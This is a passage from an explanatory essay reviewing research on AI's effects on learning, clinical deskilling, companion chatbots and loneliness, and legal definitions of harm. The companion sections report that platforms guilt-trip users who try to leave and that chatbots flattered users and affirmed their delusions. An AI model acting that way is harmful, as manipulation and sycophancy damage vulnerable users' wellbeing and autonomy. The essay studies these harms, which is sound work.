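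Walker and colleagues found better results when students used AI to understand material than when they used it to produce work, though neither use helped consistently. In one of the studies, American college students who mainly had AI draft their essays wrote better ones while they had access, but the advantage disappeared when they later wrote without it. If the comparator is a student who never had AI, losing that advantage did not harm the American students, but the Turkish students with the plain chatbot were harmed because they ended up behind.

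Another study in the review compared two types of problem in ordinary use on an American mathematics platform. Students can easily paste text-only problems into a chatbot, while problems with graphs are harder to copy. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems. In supervised tests, they also did worse on text problems relative to graph problems. A general decline in effort or teaching should have affected both types, so this is fairly good evidence that students lost some skill by skipping practice.

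The longest-lasting gain that Walker and colleagues mention was measured after one week, and they conclude that nobody has yet shown whether gains persist for longer. Susanna Loeb, a member of the team, told Education Week it would be "a long time" before researchers could say what AI tools do to students.

Older summaries of the research sound much more certain. *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) describes Patrick O'Neill's audit of 14 meta-analyses, which are studies that average the results of many others. All 14 had concluded that AI improves learning, but O'Neill found that they all failed basic standards. One combined a study of primary-school physical education with a study of simulations for medical students, and a few included studies with no AI tool. Many of the outcomes they averaged had little to do with academic achievement. Such an average has no clear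 meaning because nobody has defined "learning" or "using AI".

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, asked whether AI also makes people give up sooner. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults, recruited online and paid about $3 each. Participants in the first two (354 and 667 people) solved fraction problems. Those in the third (201 people) answered reading questions from practice material for a college entrance test. During practice, half or slightly more had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it each problem and solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

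The table gives the results for those last three problems, after exclusions. Wrong answers are whatever remains once solved and skipped problems are subtracted.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group / control | Skipped, AI group / control | Wrong, AI group / control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 23% / 15% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 19% / 16% |
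| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 16% / 10% |

The gaps in problems solved are 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small. The first is unreliable because Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, which the chatbot could solve for the AI group. This removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, leaving more weak participants in the AI group. For the second experiment, they tested everyone before the AI was available and excluded similar shares of both groups. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

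In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the chatbot. The 61% who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group.

Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so these results don't show that explanations are safe and answers are not. The remaining 12%, who said they had not used it, solved 89% of the problems, against 77% in the control group. Neither group had AI help, so the difference must come from chance or from who chose not to use the chatbot. The people who asked for answers may also have differed from the others from the start. All the groups had done about equally well on the initial test, but it had only three easy problems and could have missed such differences.

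### Can a quarter of an hour do damage?

*Wired* reported that ten minutes of AI might make people "lazy and dumb". The blogger Health Nerd (2026), in *Does Using AI For 10 Minutes Make You "Lazy And Dumb"?*, answers "probably not" and offers several other explanations. One is that the drop comes almost entirely from skipping, but the table suggests that skipping accounts for roughly half of each gap and wrong answers for the rest.

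Another suggestion is that people in the control group secretly used ChatGPT in another window throughout. This fits poorly with the fraction experiments, where the AI group did clearly better during practice. It is harder to dismiss for the reading experiment, where the two groups performed similarly until the AI was removed. Health Nerd also points out that people who had just lost a calculator would probably try less hard too, and nobody would conclude that calculators had harmed their brains.

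The most important objection is that a test taken minutes later cannot show lasting damage. Liu and colleagues accept this and write that they do not know whether the effect would last for hours or days, or whether it would grow or fade with daily use. Because the drop may be gone by the next morning, "damage" is the wrong word for it. Adults are also unlikely to forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes, so a loss of willingness seems more plausible than a loss of skill.

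The objection does not show that the dip is harmless, though. A pupil who gives up a little sooner after every chatbot session gets less practice each day, and over a school year the lost practice could add up to harm. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the sessions for months and test people after a break from the AI. Participants who were merely annoyed would recover during the break, so a dip that remained would suggest missed practice.

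### Colonoscopies in Poland

Experienced professionals, such as doctors who perform colonoscopies, are better subjects for a study of deskilling because they already have a skill to lose. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Specialists judge one another by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

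*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked back at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the AI was on or off depending on the date of the examination. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. The researchers compared the three months before the AI was introduced with the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its introduction.

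| Period | AI | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Not yet installed | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Off that day | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | On that day | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Detection with AI was 2.9 points higher than on days without it, but 3.1 points lower than before the system arrived. Either of these smaller differences could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues warn that a randomised trial of such a system will exaggerate the AI's benefit if the doctors who treat the no-AI group have become worse by using AI on other patients.

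A before-and-after design does not rule out other explanations. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed and their patients may have been different. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but the reason for the examination was missing from over a third of the records, which limits any adjustment. The rate fell most at the centre where it had started highest (39.7%), which may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

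Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, asks in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) whether doctors with such long experience could lose a skill in three months or had only changed their habits. The type of growth they missed also matters, since they found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per examination). The Polish team has since described its study as meant to generate hypotheses. Sánchez likewise calls the result a signal, but warns that researchers usually design trials to detect benefits, so weak evidence of harm does not establish safety.

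### Norway and Japan

Later studies have not found the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and measured how often an examination found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% before AI to 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

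Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so deskilling may be real but temporary. A Japanese study makes this less convincing. For three years, its 53 doctors also switched between working with and without AI. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), those who started with high detection rates kept improving on their unaided examinations, and the others showed no significant change.

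The Norwegian result is more reassuring about deskilling than about learning. For the less experienced doctors, an average of about 17 months passed between the first and last phases, and we would normally expect them to improve in that time. There was no comparison group of trainees who never had AI, so we can't tell whether they improved as much as they should have. Some of them also did very few examinations in the last phase.

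Researchers also dispute whether the detection rate is still a good early measure once AI is involved. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that the Japanese doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients without AI and 0.7% with it. They suggest that the software may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths. The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* points out that these rates rest on 31 and 16 cancers, and that doctors should not need AI to see tumours averaging 2 cm across, so the two groups of patients probably differed. Both sides agree that it is still unclear whether AI prevents later cancers, which will take much longer to establish.

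### Is it harm if the AI is always there?

Even if a fall in unaided skill were confirmed, people with different values could disagree about whether it counts as damage. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter replying to the Polish study, call the change "skill reallocation". They say a doctor who can rely on the AI to spot growths may give more attention to exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding which growths matter. They compare this with the use of calculators and autopilots, and argue that it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading.

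A lost skill matters more the more often the AI is unavailable. Suppose doctors found adenomas in 28% of examinations before AI, and now find them in 32% with it and 22% without it. If the AI is available for a share *a* of examinations, the average detection rate is 32*a* + 22(1 − *a*) percent, which is above 28% whenever *a* is more than 60%. If the AI is available 99% of the time, the average is 31.9%, so an occasional outage is a weak reason to call the lost skill a harm to patients. The reason is stronger if one failure could be catastrophic, or if an outage would affect every hospital at once. If the Polish figures are right, however, the AI did not make up for the lost skill even when it was available. School pupils are certain to have to work without AI, because it is banned in their exams.

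The need to check the AI is a better reason to keep the skill. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share they rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Experience gave partial protection, so a hospital that lets it decline loses some of its ability to catch the AI's mistakes. (The researchers made the suggestions wrong far more often than a real product would be.)

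This argument weakens as AI improves. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92% on written diagnostic cases, while doctors who could consult it scored 76%. If people correct few of a system's errors and overrule many of its right answers, their ability to check it does little for patients. But that has to be judged separately for each task, and someone has to keep enough skill to notice when it stops being true.

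Some skills matter because others depend on them. Liu and colleagues accept that people can delegate fractions to a calculator, but argue that a child who never masters them cannot go on to algebra. On that view, failing to acquire a basic skill is usually worse than losing it later, because an adult who has forgotten long division has already used it to learn something else. A skill can also matter to the person who has it. A doctor who can no longer work unaided may find it harder to move to a clinic without AI, or may simply regret the loss, even if every patient is better off. Whether the deployment caused harm depends on whether the definition of harm covers doctors as well as patients.

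Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately, and to schedule regular practice with the AI switched off, in simulations or on real patients. If the AI helps, practice on real patients gives some of them a worse examination now to protect others later. Simulations avoid this trade-off, provided that doctors who do well in them also do well with patients.

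## Do AI companions help or harm the people who use them?

To study how AI affects people's social lives, researchers have paid ChatGPT users to go without AI for two weeks. Most studies of AI and loneliness instead give people a chatbot to talk to. Often it is an AI companion, a conversational system built for a continuing emotional relationship. Replika gives each user an artificial friend or partner, while Character.AI offers a very large number of invented characters. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reports that Replika has 2.5 million users and Character.AI has 28 million, and that nearly three-quarters of American teenagers have tried a companion at least once.

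Studies of AI companions seem to contradict one another. In some studies companions relieved loneliness, in others they made no detectable difference, and in the longest ones heavier use was associated with feeling worse. But the studies lasted from one conversation to a year, and researchers compared companions with alternatives ranging from doing nothing to texting another student.

### From one conversation to a week

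De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, measured how lonely people felt before and after a session with a companion, and compared the change with that in people who did nothing, watched videos online or talked to another person. In a further experiment, they followed people for seven days, again with a control group. De Freitas's summary says that a session relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger, and more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, mainly, it seems, because people felt heard.

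The relief came back with each day's session, but it did not build up over the week. Someone who chats every evening may feel better each time without becoming less lonely overall. A friendship also takes longer than a week to fade after one person stops calling.

Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, and colleagues got a less favourable result. They randomly assigned first-year students to text a supportive chatbot, text another student or write in a journal. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, loneliness fell most among those who texted another student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. De Freitas objects that the students who texted each other had first met briefly in person, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions.

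UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* warns against treating the result as evidence of harm, because the chatbot appeared to ease negative moods. The researchers suspect the chatbot was less effective against loneliness because students had no chance to give something back. If a chatbot eases loneliness less than a fellow student does, whether it has failed depends on whether the lonely student could have texted a fellow student instead.

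### Three or four weeks

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 American adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day. Among the 155 who finished the 21 days, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health, a score that covers friendships, family and belonging. The Replika group wanted company more than the word-game group did after one and two weeks, but not after three.

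The trial is weak evidence that companions have no effect. With about 78 people in each group, it would very probably have missed a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, which is about the size of the effect that later research found when people gave up AI.

The two ways of asking about social effects also gave different results. People who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships (the correlation reached 0.71 by the last day), but they did not score significantly higher on the social health scale. They may have noticed a benefit that the scale did not measure, or they may have rated the chatbot's effects favorably because they liked it.

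In a larger trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 participants to talk to ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly varied whether participants typed or spoke and whether the topics were personal. Neither significantly affected loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these outcomes, though Guingrich and Graziano point out that the associations were small, with none above 0.06.

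The researchers did not assign how much people used the chatbot beyond the daily minimum, so the random assignment cannot show whether heavier use caused the differences between heavier and lighter users. Some people may have talked to the chatbot more because they were having a bad month. Participants reported slightly less loneliness at the end of the trial than at the start, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so their loneliness might have fallen anyway.

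In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) instead varied the AI's manner, adjusting a model's internal activity so that it sought or avoided a relationship with the user to different degrees. Participants then had 20 daily sessions, and the team plotted how their responses changed with how strongly the model sought a relationship. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites this study among those that found limited evidence of changes in psychological wellbeing.

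Kirk and colleagues also distinguish liking a system, which is how much someone enjoys a conversation, from wanting it, which is how strongly they feel drawn to have another. A person who enjoys the twentieth session less than the first but cannot skip it is in a worse position than one who enjoys both, although the company's records would show 20 sessions for each. In the Replika trial, people generally did not want more. Four weeks after it ended, 14 of the 65 people from the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey (22%) said they had kept using it, compared with 40 of 65 (62%) for the word games. But researchers had told these people to use a companion, so the result is weaker evidence about people who seek one out.

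### A year

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times, four months apart. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people responded at least once and 979 responded every time. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of respondents had used a chatbot socially, for example for company or advice about their lives.

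People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next. People whose chatbot use had risen also tended to feel more isolated four months later. If both effects are real, loneliness and chatbot use could each increase the other.

The second effect appeared only when Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader scale of social connection, people who felt less connected still turned to chatbots, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. Dunn's explanation is that the broader scale measures a fairly stable view of oneself, which a few months of chatting would hardly change. The result from the single question may instead reflect a passing low mood or chance. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

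*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who already used Character.AI and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Wellbeing was the average of six ratings, including life satisfaction, loneliness and support from others. The table shows how use at the start related to wellbeing a year later, in standard deviations, adjusted for initial wellbeing.

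| Use at the start | Direct association | Indirect association, through use a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Companionship, from users' own descriptions | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Companionship, as the main purpose they chose | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Willingness to confide | −0.04 | −0.02 |

None of the direct associations was statistically significant, but the indirect ones were, except where people had to choose one main purpose from a list. The indirect figure for intensity is the product of two estimates. People who were one standard deviation above average in intensity at the start were 0.42 standard deviations above average a year later, and each standard deviation of later intensity went with wellbeing 0.08 standard deviations lower. The result is about −0.03 standard deviations, or roughly 0.04 of a point on the seven-point scale.

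An effect that small would matter little to one person, though it might matter across millions of users. The chatbot also may not have caused it. Zhang and colleagues measured later use and later wellbeing in the same survey, so unhappiness could have led to the use. They also found that heavier users spent less time with other people, but they asked about that time only in the second survey, so the cause is unclear there too. Someone who becomes depressed may see fewer friends and talk to Character.AI more.

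### The people who did not come back

Almost 63% of the first group did not take the second survey, mostly because they had left the website where the team recruited them. People with higher wellbeing and people who used chatbots more intensively were less likely to return.

The missing people could change the result in either direction. Suppose a study starts with 100 heavy users, and the 37 who return have lost an average of 0.3 points of wellbeing. If the other 63 gained an average of 0.2 points, perhaps because they found friends and had no time for paid surveys, the average change for all 100 is close to zero. If the 63 lost an average of 0.6 points, the average loss for all 100 is about 0.5.

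Zhang and colleagues corrected for dropout by estimating how likely each person was to return. This can adjust for differences they recorded, but it relies on assumptions about anything they didn't record, such as a crisis in month seven. Dropout also makes the raw averages misleading. Mean life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the group that took the second survey had been less happy to begin with.

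### Two weeks without AI

For their own experiment, Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites. The one-day group served as the control, because people asked to give up nothing might have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

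| Outcome | Effect of the longer break, in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | Yes |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | Yes |
| How often people met others in person | +0.18 | Yes |
| Feeling supported by others | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | No |
| Daily working time | −0.05 | No |

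A fall of 0.10 would move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile, so the effect is small. Mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly. The result is striking because these people were not using ChatGPT for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and only 3.2% of the conversations the team collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

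Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces small requests for help to other people, such as asking a relative for a recipe. In written answers, 7.7% of the longer-break group described turning to people for such help. About 42% said their social life had improved and another 42% saw little or no change.

The later fall in loneliness may be a lasting effect of the two-week break, or it may have happened because those who took the break were still partly abstaining. Participants were free to use AI again, but those who had taken the longer break reported using it considerably less than the others. Usage records, which 326 people shared, did not confirm a significant difference in use.

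Dropout was also uneven. By the end of the break, 14% of the longer-break group had left, compared with 26% of the control group, who stood to earn only $5.71 for abstaining instead of $80. The estimates were similar after Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to account for dropout. Everyone in the study had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, an offer that a person who depended on it might well have refused.

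### Does removal reverse the effect of long use?

The experiment shows that years of ChatGPT made these people lonelier by 0.10 only if stopping for two weeks undid the effect of using it. If someone had lost touch with friends over three years, they would not get them back in two weeks, and the experiment would understate the harm. It could also overstate the harm, because people who have just given something up often make a special effort to fill the time, and that effort may not last.

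The fall in loneliness was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while daily minutes of use made no difference. This may reflect a cumulative effect, and Zhao and colleagues propose that ChatGPT may have become part of long-term users' routines. Early adopters may also have differed from later users from the start.

An experiment like this would be harder to interpret with companions, because users may grieve for them. De Freitas reports that after Replika removed erotic role-play, users' Reddit posts became sadder and contained more signs of poor mental health. If Replika users became lonelier during a two-week break, the companion might have been helping them, or they might be going through withdrawal, as smokers do when they quit. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to keep following people until the distress had time to pass.

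Removing AI from people who use it is still more practical than introducing it to people who don't because, as Zhao and colleagues note, it will become difficult to find people who have never used AI and could start for an experiment. But people who give up AI in 2026 still live among people who use it. A colleague who might once have helped them with a problem may now reply that ChatGPT could do it, and an experiment on individuals can't recreate the office as it was before AI.

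### Is dependence a harm in itself?

Suppose a Replika user talks to the companion for an hour every night, would be distraught to lose it, and is as happy as before they started using it. If harm is defined by wellbeing, this user has not been harmed. *Affective AI Safety* instead treats one-sided attachment as a source of harm in itself, because the user brings real needs to a relationship in which the system has nothing at stake.

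De Freitas accepts that the attachment is real but thinks it can be good for people. Users show the four signs that psychologists look for in attachment: they keep the companion close, suffer when they lose it, turn to it for comfort, and draw confidence from it in the rest of their lives, though De Freitas concedes that the evidence for the last is thin. In one survey, Replika users felt closer to the companion than to anyone except a family member. In De Freitas's view, attachment becomes a problem when a company exploits it or makes it unreliable. An audit of five major companion platforms found that all of them used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave, such as making them feel guilty for neglecting the companion.

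Frequent use, a feeling of closeness and distress at loss do not establish addiction, because they are also found in happy friendships. Better evidence would be that people try to cut down and fail, or keep using a companion after they have stopped enjoying it, so it helps to measure wanting separately from liking.

Even so, dependence that does no harm today can hurt the user later if the company changes the companion's personality, raises the price or closes down. It seems reasonable to record dependence as a risk while the user is well, and as a harm once the user cannot leave or is hurt by the loss. Making users feel guilty for saying goodbye is a process harm from the start.

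### Comfort in place of company

Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and there is nothing else. On this view, whether a chatbot helps or harms someone depends on what they would otherwise have had. For example, a widower might start talking to an AI companion in the evenings and stop going to his choir. If his loneliness score stays the same, he has not been harmed under a definition based on feelings, but he has under one that counts time with other people. His absence might also harm the choir. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about friends and relatives, who lose company and support when someone turns to an AI instead but never appear in a survey of users.

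If the widower had no choir and nobody to call, the same evenings would look clearly beneficial. Companions can also help people reconnect with one another. In another of Dunn's studies, people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it than people who used AI for something unrelated.

A single product may both help and harm its users. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, reports on research suggesting that companions that mimic emotional intelligence could improve users' mental health while possibly harming their offline relationships. A regulator could not decide what to do by averaging those two outcomes.

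Loneliness scores can also mislead. Loneliness is roughly the gap between the company people want and the company they have, so a score can fall because someone has stopped wanting company. *Affective AI Safety* argues that a person used to a companion that never disagrees or needs anything may find human relationships harder to bear, and may no longer notice what is missing. There is little direct evidence yet of how often people's preferences change in this way.

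### Rare disasters and good averages

The worst reported outcomes are suicide and delusion. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites press accounts of people whose chatbots kept affirming beliefs increasingly detached from reality. Some of these people were hospitalized against their will. Families described weeks of growing reliance, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, and rarely pointed to a single catastrophic reply. Some families have gone to court over cases like these.

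The studies described above could hardly have detected such cases. If one user in 100,000 came to this kind of harm each year, Fang's four-week trial of 981 people would have had less than one chance in a thousand of including a case. The same rate would mean at least 10,000 cases a year among the billion or more people who, by Hedrih's account, use such tools. Averages would not reveal them either. If one person in 1,000 lost three standard deviations of wellbeing, the average would fall by only 0.003 standard deviations.

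Press reports have the opposite weakness, because they describe individual cases but don't show how common they are. Some people develop delusions or take their own lives without ever using a chatbot, so counting the chatbot users who do doesn't show how many the chatbot harmed. *Affective AI Safety* cites an analysis of users who had suffered bad outcomes, in which more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning that they flattered the user or agreed too readily. This figure is alarming, but it would be stronger evidence if researchers had also checked the messages of users who came to no harm.

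AI companions may also save lives in rare cases. De Freitas cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped stop them from taking their own lives. People can be wrong about what saved them, but an evaluation that counts reported deaths and ignores reported rescues is unfair. Whether rescues can offset deaths is a separate question, and many people would say a company may not trade one user's life for another's.

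Some groups may face more risk than the average user. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with few social contacts who sought emotional support from companions. Guingrich and Graziano found no such pattern when they compared 31 vulnerable Replika users with 47 others, but the groups were small, and the study measured how much people thought the chatbot had affected them. Teenagers are largely missing from this research. Both year-long studies surveyed adults, and the average age in Folk and Dunn's was 40.

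Anderson and colleagues argue that ordinary testing also misses harm that builds up over many sessions. Developers train models partly on which reply people prefer in the moment, and people often prefer an agreeable reply even if it makes a bad decision more likely. Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer an optional mode and judge it by later outcomes, such as users' regret and progress towards their own goals. The proposal is sensible, though regret would be a poor measure for someone whose delusion is still growing.

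### Time, measurement and values

Results are less favourable in the two year-long studies than in the short ones, possibly because companions help at first and harm later. A companion could relieve loneliness tonight and leave someone with fewer friends next year. But the difference may also come from the research methods, since almost all the short studies are experiments and both year-long ones are surveys. None of this research randomly assigned people to use a companion for a year, so how much of the difference comes from time is still unknown.

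Differences in measurement explain much of the remaining disagreement. Folk and Dunn got different answers from two scales given to the same people, and the companionship result in the Character.AI study depended on how the team asked about companionship. The choice of comparison matters just as much. A chatbot can be better than an evening with nothing to do and worse than talking to another student, so studies that find these results don't contradict each other. Researchers could settle much of the disagreement by agreeing on a few scales and using the same control activities.

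Better studies would not settle the disagreement about values. A five-year trial might find that companion users end up no lonelier than everyone else, spend three fewer hours a week with other people, and say they would be devastated to lose the companion. Someone who cares about how people feel would call the product harmless, while someone who values human company for its own sake would call it a failure. A parent might care only whether any users had died.

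## How do laws and company policies define harm before it appears?

People who write rules have to define harm, usually before anyone has seen the late effects, and even while parents and psychologists still disagree about whether, for example, an AI companion has failed its users. Some rules determine which events a company must report to the authorities, while others determine who can claim compensation and how long they have to claim it. For very large disasters, lawmakers and AI companies set thresholds that call for precautions before the first one happens.

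### Incidents and hazards

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, separates harm that has happened from harm that might happen. It defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads" to harm. This includes harm to health, property, communities or the environment, as well as violations of rights and disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI hazard is something that could plausibly lead to an incident, including a near miss.

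These definitions can cover harm that develops slowly. They include harm to mental health, allow the harm to last a long time, and set no deadline for it to appear. Perset and Aranda chose the phrase "series of events" so that small incidents could add up to a serious one. However, each of those incidents is already harmful by definition, whereas no single use looks harmful when the harm is cumulative. To apply the phrase to cumulative harm, an analyst would have to treat the whole history of use as the series.

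*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) proposes a stricter framework for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It defines a harm event as a case where harm definitely occurred, and a harm issue as one where there was a reasonable probability of harm. In both cases, a clear chain of events must lead from the AI's behaviour to the harm, and the harm must be one that would not have occurred without that behaviour. In effect, the framework requires a case to meet the counterfactual account of harm before it is included in a database.

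Some definitions of harm separate tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income, from intangible harm, such as psychological suffering, because people agree more readily about whether tangible harm occurred. Strict definitions are meant to make incident counts more consistent. Two public databases show a steep rise in AI incidents, but their totals differ substantially, probably because their editors define and collect incidents differently.

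The EU's AI Act attaches a legal duty to its definition. Under Article 73, suppliers of high-risk AI systems must report any "serious incident" to national authorities. This means an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
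- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" matters because people often act on what an AI system tells them. If a system misreads a scan and a doctor relying on that reading gives the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly contributed to the injury. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) complains that many terms in the definition are vague or undefined. The European Commission issued draft guidance in September 2025 to clarify them. The accompanying notice, *AI Act* (2025), lists early detection of risks among the aims of the duty.

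Companies have between 2 and 15 days to report an incident, depending on its type and severity, according to Jones Walker, another law firm. For a slow harm, the start of that period matters more than its length. A company must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. If nobody has connected a user's illness with the system, the company is not aware of any incident. The Act also obliges suppliers to monitor high-risk systems in use, but a company that monitors only crashes and error rates will not detect that a user has become depressed.

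Article 73's reporting duty was due to start in August 2026, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from the same date. But in May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws. Because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, it will probably produce few reports before those rules take effect.

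### One slow harm under three definitions

Suppose that in January 2027 a nineteen-year-old student starts talking to an AI companion every evening. No single conversation would trouble a reviewer. She gradually stops seeing her friends, and in January 2030 a doctor diagnoses her with depression. In January 2032 a long trial finds that, of every 100 people like her, 15 become depressed when using this companion and 10 without it.

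| | OECD | CSET | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028: she sees less of her friends | Hazard, if illness is a plausible result | Issue at most | Nothing to report |
| 2030: the diagnosis | Incident, if the companion contributed | No event without a clear chain of causes | Nothing, unless the system is high-risk and someone sees a likely link |
| 2032: the trial result | Incident | Event for users as a group, doubtful for her | Reportable only if the system is high-risk |

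The harm would count earliest under the OECD definition, because a hazard needs only a plausible danger. This low threshold is also the definition's weakness, since almost any product people use every evening could plausibly harm someone.

CSET's requirement is hard to meet for one person even after the trial. Assuming the companion prevented no cases, 10 of the 15 users who become depressed would have become depressed anyway, so the chance that it caused this student's depression is about one in three. But Hoffmann and Frase allow the victim to be a group, so an analyst could record one harm to the companion's users without naming anyone.

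The EU rule probably would not cover the student's case, because companion apps are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, although an app that read emotions from her face or voice could be. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. If the companion runs on such a model, the model's maker might have to report an incident even though the companion's maker does not.

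The three definitions fit a lost skill even less well. The pupil in the invented school who can no longer start a problem without a hint has no injury or damaged property, and a violated right would be hard to show. However long the school waits, none of the definitions clearly covers this pupil.

### Time limits for suing

Someone who wants compensation has to sue within a limitation period, usually a few years. If the period starts at the wrongful act, it can end before the victim falls ill. Hans Moor, a Swiss mechanic, worked with asbestos until the 1970s and learned in 2004 that he had a cancer that asbestos causes. Swiss courts rejected the compensation claim because the law allowed only ten years from the exposure. In *Howald Moor and Others v. Switzerland* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this violated the right of access to a court.

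Many legal systems avoid this result with a discovery rule, which starts the time limit for suing when the injured person knew, or should have known, about the injury. The US Supreme Court applied this idea to a cumulative harm in *Urie v. Thompson* (1949). Tom Urie had breathed silica dust on steam locomotives for about thirty years before lung disease forced him to stop working. If the limit had started with the first damage to his lungs, he would have sued far too late. The court reasoned that the injury came from long exposure, not any one moment, so the limit started when the accumulated effects appeared.

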